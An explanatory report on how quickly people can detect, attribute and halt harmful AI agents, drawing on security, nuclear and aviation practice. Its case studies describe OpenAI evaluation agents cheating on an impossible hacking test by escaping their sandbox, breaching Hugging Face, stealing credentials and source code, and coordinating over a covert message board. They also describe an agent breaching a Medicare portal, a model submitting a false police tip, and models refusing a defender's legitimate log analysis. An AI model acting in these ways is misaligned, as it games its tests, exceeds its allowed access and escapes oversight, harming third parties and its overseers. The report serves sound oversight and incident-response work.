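# Response latency in governing fast-acting AI systems

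## What response latency is and how to measure it

Response latency is the time from the start of a harmful activity to the moment an intervention against it takes effect. It matters for AI governance because more and more software acts without a person approving each step. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, accounts or machines, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, and its examples include running code and sending messages to other agents. Agents can also pay an invoice, change a program or log in to another organisation's computers. When an agent does something like this wrongly, the harm continues until someone stops it. That may be the company that runs the agent, a bank, a stock exchange, a regulator or sometimes an authority in another country.

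Response latency starts when the harm begins, which may be long before any alert. A company that shuts down an agent four minutes after an alert has a latency of four minutes only if the alert came as soon as the harm began.

### The five parts

A response has up to five parts:

1. Detecting the activity: a person or a monitoring program registers that something is wrong.
2. Attributing it: someone finds out which system, and which person or organisation behind it, caused the event.
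3. Deciding what to do about it.
4. Carrying out the intervention, for instance by revoking a password or closing a payment channel.
5. Confirming that it worked.

Not every response needs all five. A halt, meaning an intervention that stops an activity already under way, can come before attribution. For example, a bank employee who sees money draining away can close the payment channel first and find out later which program was sending it. Attribution is necessary when the intervention must be directed at a specific target. A bank cannot freeze an account, that is, block it until someone lifts the block, without knowing which account, and a government cannot give an order to a company it has not identified. The decision can also take almost no time if someone made it beforehand, as with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses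 a set limit.

Other parts can overlap. Investigators can trace the operator while engineers stop the agent, and an engineer can log in and prepare the shutdown while a manager decides whether to order it. Two parts that run at the same time take only as long as the longer one.

Confirmation is a slightly unusual item on the list, because a halt that works takes effect before anyone checks it, so the check adds nothing to the latency. If the halt failed, though, the latency is still growing, and only the check will reveal that. OpenAI upgraded its test security after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the upgrades proved insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September agents again got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for running software safely.

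Splitting latency into stages matters because the total doesn't show what to fix. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives a single figure for the September escape. If nobody noticed anything during that time, the remedy would be better monitoring, but if a prompt alert was followed by hours of meetings, it would be giving someone the authority to shut the agent down.

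Some researchers do time the parts separately. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for handling incidents caused by agents, reports a check time (from when a rule fires to the conclusion that an incident has happened), a response time (containing the damage and repairing it) and an eradication time (writing a new rule to prevent a repeat). The checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time. Containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work, because restoring an environment also takes many steps. The measurement starts when a rule fires, so it leaves out any harm that happened earlier.

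Records of real incidents are much patchier. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined a public database of 5,856 data breaches and found 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software. Only 473 of those entries had any timing information beyond the date of the incident, and only five gave an exact figure for how long the intruders took to carry data away. The entries also don't always measure time from the same starting point. The database defines both discovery time and containment time as running from the first compromise, so containment time should never be shorter than discovery time. Yet one entry from 2015 lists a year to discovery and 15 days to containment. Whoever filed it presumably counted the 15 days from discovery, which would make a containment time of about a year look like two weeks. Anyone comparing published response times faces this problem.

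### Time to irreversible harm

Whether a latency is short enough depends on the time to irreversible harm, which is the time from the start of the harmful activity to the point after which nobody can undo the damage. If an agent garbles a file that has a backup, a response the next morning may be soon enough. If it publishes a trade secret or deletes the only copy of a database, the harm is irreversible as soon as the action completes.

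Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic had its model Claude classify just under a million of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. Claude assessed each action in isolation, so this method would miss a chain of reversible steps with an irreversible result.

Cleaning up afterwards is a poor plan for the minority of actions that are irreversible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback, which restores a system to an earlier state, may be impossible once an agent has taken a consequential and irreversible action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that such actions need real-time intervention, including a confirmation prompt before any high-impact step and limits on automation that the deploying organisation can adjust.

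Harm can also accumulate or happen all at once. When it accumulates, as when money is lost payment by payment, every minute saved reduces the harm. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) calculates risk by multiplying the probability that an agent crosses a boundary by the expected impact and the expected time until containment. This formula suits harm that accumulates but fits badly in cases like the deleted database, where a response one minute too late is about as useless as one a day too late.

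### Schwartau's rule

Computer security has had a rule for this comparison since the 1990s. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented it to practitioners; Winn Schwartau, a security author and company president, later recalled in Times Higher Education working out the idea on bar napkins in Warsaw while the hosts were five hours late. Protection holds only if the time it withstands an attack exceeds the time needed to detect the attack plus the time needed to react:

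P > D + R

Here P is protection time, D is detection time and R is reaction time. In the terms used above, P corresponds to the time to irreversible harm, and R covers everything from detection until the intervention takes effect.

A later article by Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second. The robbers expect the police to take two minutes, which is the low end of the article's own range of two to five minutes for calling the police, assessing the call, sending a car and driving there. With P at zero the rule fails, and the shop has an exposure time E = D + R, here 121 seconds. The owner must then work out how much a thief can carry off in that time. Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold.

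The few usable entries in the breach database suggest that the pessimism is fair, although they are too few to prove much about breaches in general. In all four cases where Farhang and Grossklags could compare exact figures, the data had left before the victim discovered the breach. In one of them, the data left after two days and the victim discovered the breach after fifteen. P was smaller than D alone in all four cases, so even an instant reaction would have come too late.

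Suppose an AI agent wrongly pays out $2,000 every ten seconds, in payments that cannot be recalled. The company takes one minute to detect the error, ten minutes to decide what to do, and one minute to halt the agent. In those twelve minutes, the agent makes 72 payments, totaling $144,000. If the decision takes one second instead, the response time falls to 121 seconds, and the agent makes about 12 payments, totaling $24,000. The table adds three variations.

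| Arrangement | Payments stop after | Payments lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spends 30 minutes finding the agent's operator before a ten-minute decision | 42 minutes | 252 | $504,000 |
| Ten-minute decision, no attribution first | 12 minutes | 72 | $144,000 |
| One-second decision | 2 minutes 1 second | 12 | $24,000 |
| Ten-minute decision, but the system allows only one payment every two minutes | 12 minutes | 6 | $12,000 |
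| Ten-minute decision, but every payment waits 15 minutes before it leaves | 12 minutes | 0 | $0 |

One can satisfy Schwartau's rule either by responding faster or by making the harm arrive later. The one-second decision is an attempt at the first and removes five sixths of the original loss. Deciding even faster would gain almost nothing, because detection and execution take up 120 of the remaining 121 seconds. The last two rows show the second approach, with the decision still slow. Capping the rate of payments reduces the loss more than the one-second decision does. A hold, which delays each payment before it completes, reduces the loss to zero, provided the halt also cancels the payments still waiting. Only the hold satisfies the rule, because its fifteen-minute delay is longer than the twelve-minute response.

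Delays also hold up legitimate payments. To limit this, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests suspending only the agent's planned steps that depend on the outcome of the held action and letting the rest continue. Fast decisions, however, carry a greater risk of stopping something harmless.

The example also shows that the point of no return can depend on the victim. A company that can absorb a loss of at most $50,000 reaches its limit after 4 minutes and 10 seconds. The response comes well before then if the decision takes one second, but nearly eight minutes too late if the decision takes ten minutes.

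Averages can hide a failure of the rule. In Schwartau's network example, detection takes ten seconds, notifying someone two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard five minutes and fixing the problem two minutes, for a total exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. But the two minutes for notification are an assumed average, and Schwartau says the real figure can be as high as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. At the payment agent's rate, 64 hours would cost about $46 million. Raftari proposes a stricter test for agents, which compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time the alert and the stop need under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once. This is the better comparison because an attack or a malfunction can happen when the response is slower than average.

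### Why "machine speed" is not one number

Writers on AI governance often say that agents act at "machine speed" without saying how fast that is. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) describes decisions happening in milliseconds and by the thousand. Trading software can be faster than that, acting within microseconds (millionths of a second), but most agents are slower. An agent built on a language model has to generate text before each action, which usually takes seconds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasts about 45 seconds and may contain many actions. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A campaign of many agents may last for days, as the one against Hugging Face did according to OpenAI's *The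 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Whether a ten-minute human decision is fast enough depends on the system. Ten minutes is far too slow for a trading program, spans about thirteen median turns of a coding agent, and is negligible in a three-day campaign. The number of agents also matters, because a thousand agents that each act once every ten seconds together take a hundred actions a second, though no single agent is especially fast.

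In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) base their case for automatic enforcement on one AI-assisted intruder that moved from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. They argue that a person cannot notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time, and they propose automatic checks that take less than a tenth of a second, a design they have not yet tested. They are right about that one step. But an intrusion usually has many steps, and a person who is too late to stop the second may still be in time to stop the one that does lasting damage. The speed of a single action is enough to justify automatic enforcement only when that action is irreversible.

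### Latency as a design choice

Much of the time a response takes is determined before anything goes wrong. Schwartau's figure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds includes no time for deciding, because management must already have agreed on a reaction to each kind of detected event. The administrator on duty then acts first and calls the managers and lawyers afterwards. Schwartau had seen companies come to a virtual standstill during an attack because they lacked such a policy.

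Technical defaults also affect response latency. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve every action, so a harmful step has to wait for a person, at least in principle. Users can turn the approvals off. Anthropic found that newer users turned them off completely in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so many of them were evidently still watching. But they had moved from checking actions beforehand to reacting afterward, so their latency came to depend on how quickly they noticed trouble.

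Staffing can affect response latency more than any technology. Early on 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was taking it to Geneva, so the Swiss authorities needed no time for detection or attribution. The plane landed at 6:02 without a Swiss fighter escort because the air force worked only from 8:00 to 12:00 and from 13:30 to 17:00. Italian and French jets had gone up instead. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss Air Force finally on call around the clock* (2020), Switzerland extended its standby hours in 2019 and, from the last day of 2020, kept two armed jets ready to take off within 15 minutes at any hour. The jets were no faster, but the change required about 100 extra posts and some 30 million Swiss francs a year. The service had flown fifteen missions against rule-breaking aircraft in 2020.

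## How long it takes to notice a harmful agent and find its operator

Unlike the Ethiopian co-pilot, a harmful AI agent rarely identifies itself, and detecting it and finding its operator can each take days or months. The best-documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in a sandbox with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. They got out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them pass.

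Both companies have published accounts with exact times. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and the longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The table lists the main events in UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sat 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
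| Sun 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected server offline |
| Tue 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the open internet |
| Thu 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server gives internal data to an agent |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a production server |
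| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| Thu 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, source unknown |
| Fri 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| Sun 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
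| Mon 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| Tue 21 July | OpenAI discloses publicly that its models were responsible |

The 17,600 hacking actions made up the agent's whole campaign, and the last part of that campaign took two and a half days. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports this correctly. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) wrongly puts the agent inside Hugging Face for two and a half days before it carried out the 17,600 actions. OpenAI's log shows 57 hours and 36 minutes between the first leak from a production server and the last recovered action.

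*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a video of an OpenAI conference talk, lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July. OpenAI's written report gives the date as 17 July. When *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) summarised the case in late July, it was still unclear when OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own. The August report has since clarified that the alert came on 19 July and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July.

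The sources still disagree about when the agents first had full privileges on the outside system they used as a base. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, says they were running commands with those privileges from 04:01 on 9 July. The first confirmed access of this kind in OpenAI's log is at 11:34. The gap of seven and a half hours changes nothing important here, but it shows that two organisations with full logs can time the same event differently.

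### The average pace

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is 107 hours and 46 minutes, or 6,466 minutes:

17,600 actions ÷ 6,466 minutes ≈ 2.7 actions per minute, or one every 22 seconds

According to noze's daily figures, the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July, an average of one every 76 seconds, and 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The true numbers are probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

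Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so no single agent needed to be fast. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts and messages.

The intrusion lasted for days because nobody was reading the agents' actions as they happened, not because the agents were too fast for people to follow. If a reviewer needed one minute to judge each action, three reviewers working around the clock would have kept up with the average pace, and six with the busiest day. The work would have been tedious, because most of the actions failed and led nowhere.

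Reading the 17,600 logged actions afterwards, at a minute each, would take one person about seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI models to go through the log and reports finishing in hours what would usually take days. The analysis started late because the first models it tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

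### Detection

Hugging Face has not said exactly when it noticed the intrusion. Its detection, decision and cut-off together took at most 57 hours and 36 minutes from the first leak. The agents got in early on a Saturday morning, and their last recovered action came on Monday afternoon. This is close to Schwartau's worst case, the 64-hour weekend. Hugging Face doesn't blame the weekend outright, but one of its fixes was to make sure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's three alerts also fell on weekends, one on a Saturday and two on Sundays, though that may be chance.

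According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. SANS, a security training organisation, likewise describes low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face's first disclosure seems to contradict this, since it credits the discovery to an AI system that correlated signals. Both accounts can be true if the system did correlate the signals, but only after a delay.

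The late response mattered more for some harms than for others. Within 26 minutes of the first leak, agents had posted Hugging Face credentials on a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's servers. Almost no human response would have been quick enough to prevent that, although revoking the credentials could still limit their use. The agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on Monday, 44 hours after the leak. A response at any time on Saturday or Sunday would have prevented the download.

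OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came ten days and nine and a half hours after the first recovered action, and it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If those later agents had been harder to detect, the company might have taken even longer to find out about the breach.

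OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it doesn't say how many harmless experiments the monitor would flag.

### Decision

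Agents gained administrator rights on an internal server at 20:15 on 26 June. The next day, the monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network and raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Part of the difficulty may have been that the evaluation was meant to test hacking, so a network scan can look like the test working as planned. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent using the message board a month before, and had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the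 message board.

The agents kept their access for another eight days, until their traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI reacted much faster to the outage than it had to the alert. It opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt server online at 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

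It is unclear whether a halt on 27 June would have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that started later and got out through a different weakness, so stopping one run would not by itself have stopped the next. But a halt might have led someone to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were communicating with one another, before OpenAI launched thousands more. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

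The alert on 19 July led OpenAI to halt the runs, but the halt did not begin until 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, gained full control of a host machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the halt began. OpenAI doesn't say how long it investigated that afternoon and how long it took to decide.

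The full shutdown took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. They then found another version still running, which is the kind of problem the confirmation step is meant to catch, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The teams on call for the most severe alerts are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

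Under such a rule, the decision on 27 June should have been the opposite, because the responders knew the alert was real. On 19 July, pausing the agents even a full hour after the alert would have stopped them at 13:03, well before they read the secrets. It is unclear whether staff can keep to the rule. The September escape happened after OpenAI had published these plans, and it still took two and a half hours to stop.

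### Attribution

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. It closed the weakness that had let them in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do all of this on its own systems without identifying a suspect. Three days after it cut off the agents, the company still did not know which model had driven the attack, and it had reported the case to law enforcement without naming a suspect.

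Hugging Face's cut-off ended what remained of the intrusion, but it may not explain all of the decline in activity. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that the attack was already winding down. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July.

Hugging Face also couldn't stop the agents at their source. OpenAI's hacking evaluations continued for another six days, until the halt on 19 July, and in that time agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A victim can secure its own systems without knowing who runs the agents, but somebody has to identify the operator before the operator can switch them off. Switching them off protects everyone else they might reach, and in this case the agents had already used accounts on other companies' services.

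Identifying the operator took about a week from the cut-off and happened almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

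Each company therefore held part of the evidence. They had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking as a worried customer and did not make the connection until three days later. It did so within a day and a half of the alert on the 19th. Most of the week had passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to investigate.

This case was also favourable because the victim and the operator were both willing to share what they had. When the operator is abroad and unwilling, investigators may have to formally request evidence, which is far slower.

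### Two quieter incidents

Other agents have gone unreported for much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear of it until September, a delay of nine weeks to four months, depending on the exact dates. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The two dates alone don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which would be a failure of detection, and how much came afterwards, which would be a failure to report it.

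In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip apparently did little damage because it had ended up in spam, not because of Anthropic's monitoring.

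An agent can submit a false tip within seconds by filling in one form on a website. This causes no outage or burst of traffic, and no halt could have been fast enough to stop it. Early detection could still have let Anthropic withdraw the tip before a detective spent time on it. The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions and still took days to notice, so it isn't surprising that a single action took months. How soon someone notices an agent seems to depend more on the disturbance it causes than on the harm it does.

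### How fast intruders spread

Security firms publish a measure that helps to judge these delays, called breakout time. It is the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another in the same network. The security firm CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds, the figure that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use.

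CrowdStrike sells products for stopping intruders quickly, so it benefits commercially from alarming numbers, and its figures cover only the intrusions it sees. It also advised OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. The downward trend is probably real, but the exact averages are less certain.

By this measure, OpenAI's agents were not especially quick. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face production server at 16:07 on 11 July and had confirmed control of several servers by 17:58, just under two hours later. The comparison is rough because the agents reached some servers by repeating the same break-in rather than by moving from one to the next. Still, it suggests that a company that can't respond to an ordinary criminal within half an hour is at risk even when no AI is involved.

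Defenders take much longer to notice intruders than intruders take to spread. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm with a similar commercial interest, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in 2024 spent a median of 11 days inside a network before anyone discovered them. The median was 10 days when the victim found them and 26 when an outsider raised the alarm. Hugging Face was faster, at under two and a half days.

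### Legal reporting deadlines

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows developers of the most advanced models 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows large developers 72 hours.

The reporting deadlines in California and New York depend on when the developer learns of an incident, not when the harm begins. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident, shortened to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. In the version of its law that the state legislature passed in 2025, that period began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Without the second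 condition, a company could postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

If both laws had applied to the Hugging Face breach and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI would have met both, since it disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The last recovered action on Hugging Face's systems had occurred eight days before that disclosure. A developer can comply with either law and still have a response latency of weeks, because the time it takes to notice an incident doesn't count toward the deadline.

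It's also doubtful that the breach, a theft of credentials and source code, would have qualified, because SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The reports go to state authorities, so neither deadline would by itself have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face or the Australian government.

A reporting deadline does not stop an agent, because filing a report doesn't revoke a password or end a run. The official who receives the report would also need the power to order a halt, which measures such as the AI Kill Switch Act address. Early reports can still shorten later responses. If OpenAI had told other companies in early July that its agents were exchanging messages and finding ways onto the internet, Hugging Face might have had some idea whom to call on the 13th. But a deadline that starts at discovery would have required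 such a warning only if OpenAI had already recognised what its agents were doing.

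## Which decisions people can make in time and which must be automatic

An alert is of little use if the people who receive it cannot decide in time. Older industries have had to settle which decisions to leave to people, and the time they allow depends on the task. Designers of nuclear plants must not rely on an operator to do anything useful in roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault, because the operator has to work out what is wrong. Airline pilots have to respond to a collision warning within five seconds, but they only have to follow an instruction they have already practised.

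### The 30-minute rule

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide the Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, contains the British version of the nuclear rule. If a fault can become dangerous within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically. They should also work without human help for about that long, for instance by holding enough cooling water.

ONR admits that the 30-minute figure doesn't come from a systematic study of how long operators need, which would vary by fault and plant. It argues instead that people are most likely to make mistakes right after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation. The risk falls as they get time to think. The 30-minute margin requires engineers to build safety systems large enough that nobody has to hurry.

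For each fault, the plant's owner works out the last moment at which a safety system can start and still make the plant safe. Manual action counts as protection only if the operators would finish it before then. The calculation assumes that they do nothing for 30 minutes after the alarm, or for longer if the diagnosis takes longer:

time of alarm + the longer of (30 minutes, diagnosis time) + time to act < last safe moment

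Suppose the alarm sounds one minute after the fault, and the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose it and five to act. They would probably finish at minute 18, but the designers may assume they finish no earlier than minute 36. If the last safe moment is minute 40, manual action is acceptable. If it is minute 25, the response must be automatic, even though the operators would probably have acted in time. This applies Schwartau's comparison with a minimum value for the reaction time.

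The variants differ partly in when the clock starts. ONR starts it when the alarm reaches the operator. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), a common standard of western European regulators, starts it at the fault, so a slow alarm leaves operators less time to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to go on foot.

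The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered its own time criterion but decided against new requirements. According to *Item B-17*, its staff raised the question in 1978 and later estimated that developing the criteria and automating more of the operators' tasks would cost $72 million across 143 plants. They closed the matter in 2000 because they judged that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Engineers who need a figure can calculate and validate one for each manual action using methods in the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

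The British rule still allows operators to act during the confusion of the first half hour. They may start a safety system before the automatic trigger does, or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly.

ONR also accepts quicker reactions when the job is simple. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in less than 30 minutes because the driver is already paying attention, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. A developer watching a coding agent with a stop key within reach is in much the same position. The comparison doesn't extend to an engineer who is paged at 3 a.m. and must judge whether a network scan is part of a test.

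Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, agents may keep running while the on-call team checks whether an alert is false. This is almost the reverse of what happens in a nuclear plant, where the automatic protection would already be running and the staff would spend the half hour finding out what had happened.

### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

Airliners carry a computer called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. Every second it recalculates how long it will be until another aircraft is closest. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes the sequence at cruising height:

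1. With 48 seconds to go, a voice in the cockpit announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre.
2. With 35 seconds to go, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".
3. The pilots begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.
4. If the gap is still too small, TCAS calls for a steeper climb or descent, or reverses the direction.
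5. Once the danger has passed, the voice announces "clear of conflict" and the pilots return to their assigned height.

When an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid another at the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, each second of delay reduces the separation between them by 25 feet. This leaves no time for discussion, so the computer decides and the pilot carries out the decision. Most proposals for human oversight of AI assume the opposite arrangement, in which the machine proposes and a person decides.

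On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a cargo Boeing with two pilots were flying at the same height towards the German town of Überlingen. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after the order began, TCAS issued instructions to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's pilot obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already started down. When a copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, and all 71 people died.

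Either the controller or TCAS alone would have prevented the collision. The BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's finding that there would also have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

The rules available to the crews didn't settle whether TCAS or the controller had priority when their instructions conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual listed looking out of the window and following the controller as the main protections, with TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, yet required pilots to follow its instructions without delay. European guidance from 1998 gave TCAS priority. International rules left the choice to the pilot's best judgement, although another passage warned against ever manoeuvring in the opposite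 direction to a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to resolve the conflict, at night, while the controller was repeating the order.

Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes an earlier near-collision, over Japan in January 2001, between two airliners with 677 people on board. A trainee controller had given one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. In October 2002 BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to this effect in November 2003. This one-sentence rule about priority came 16 months after the accident and nearly three years after the near-collision.

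Companies that run AI agents can face the same conflict between an automatic safeguard and a person, as when OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue in June despite the monitoring alert. They also need to decide beforehand which takes priority, but this should usually be easier for them because two orders to halt an agent are compatible, whereas two aircraft can both obey an order and still collide. A company can therefore let any halt override any instruction to continue, and name the people who may lift the halt. This works only where halting leaves the agent in a safe state.

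The BFU also recommended that TCAS transmit its instructions to controllers automatically. An engineer who doesn't know that a monitor deliberately halted an agent may mistake the halt for a crash and restart the agent.

### How well people supervise automation

The Boeing's pilot reacted quickly enough, switching off the autopilot about two seconds after the TCAS instruction. Twelve seconds later, the aircraft had reached the required rate of descent. The pilot had practised exactly this response in a simulator.

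The controller's difficulty was noticing the problem at all. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years on quiet nights, which left the controller alone with three aircraft on two screens. The BFU judged that a controller in this situation is more likely to lose track of the traffic from having too little work than too much. During the last five minutes, a delayed Airbus took up most of the controller's attention. People who supervise an agent that nearly always behaves well face similarly long quiet periods.

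Alarms are meant to make up for lapses of attention, but that night they failed. The radar screen would normally have shown a visual warning two and a half minutes before the collision, but technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode without this warning, and the controller didn't know it was unavailable. An audible alarm sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room heard it. BFU recommended that such alarms keep sounding until someone acknowledges them and that controllers be able to see when an alarm is out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning just over two minutes before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich, but the lines were down, and they weren't allowed under their rules to direct another centre's aircraft without coordinating first.

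One accident can't show how often supervisors fail. The NRC's cost estimate assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On these figures, giving people time makes them ten times more reliable, though still ten times less reliable than the automatic controls. But these rates are rough assumptions, and the NRC said the result of its calculation could be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

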